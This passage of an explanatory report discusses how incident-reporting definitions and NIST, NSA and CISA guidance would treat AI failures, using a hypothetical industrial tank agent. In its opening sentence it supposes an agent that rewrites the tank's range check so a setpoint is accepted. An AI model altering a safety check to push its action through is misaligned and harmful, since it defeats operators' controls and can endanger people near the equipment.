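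This definition would cover an agent that rewrote the tank's range check to get a setpoint accepted, but probably not one that chose a dangerous setpoint within its permitted range, because that agent would not have compromised any control. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the agencies ask companies to share information about control incidents and near misses, but sharing is also voluntary.

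NIST guidance may later cover the mistaken setpoint as well. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced a report on incidents, including malfunctions and unintended actions as well as attacks. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* adds that NIST is considering a separate part of its incident-response guide for harm that occurs without a cyberattack. This guidance would tell the tank's owner how to respond when a working, properly authorised AI makes a dangerous mistake, but it would not require the owner to report the mistake.
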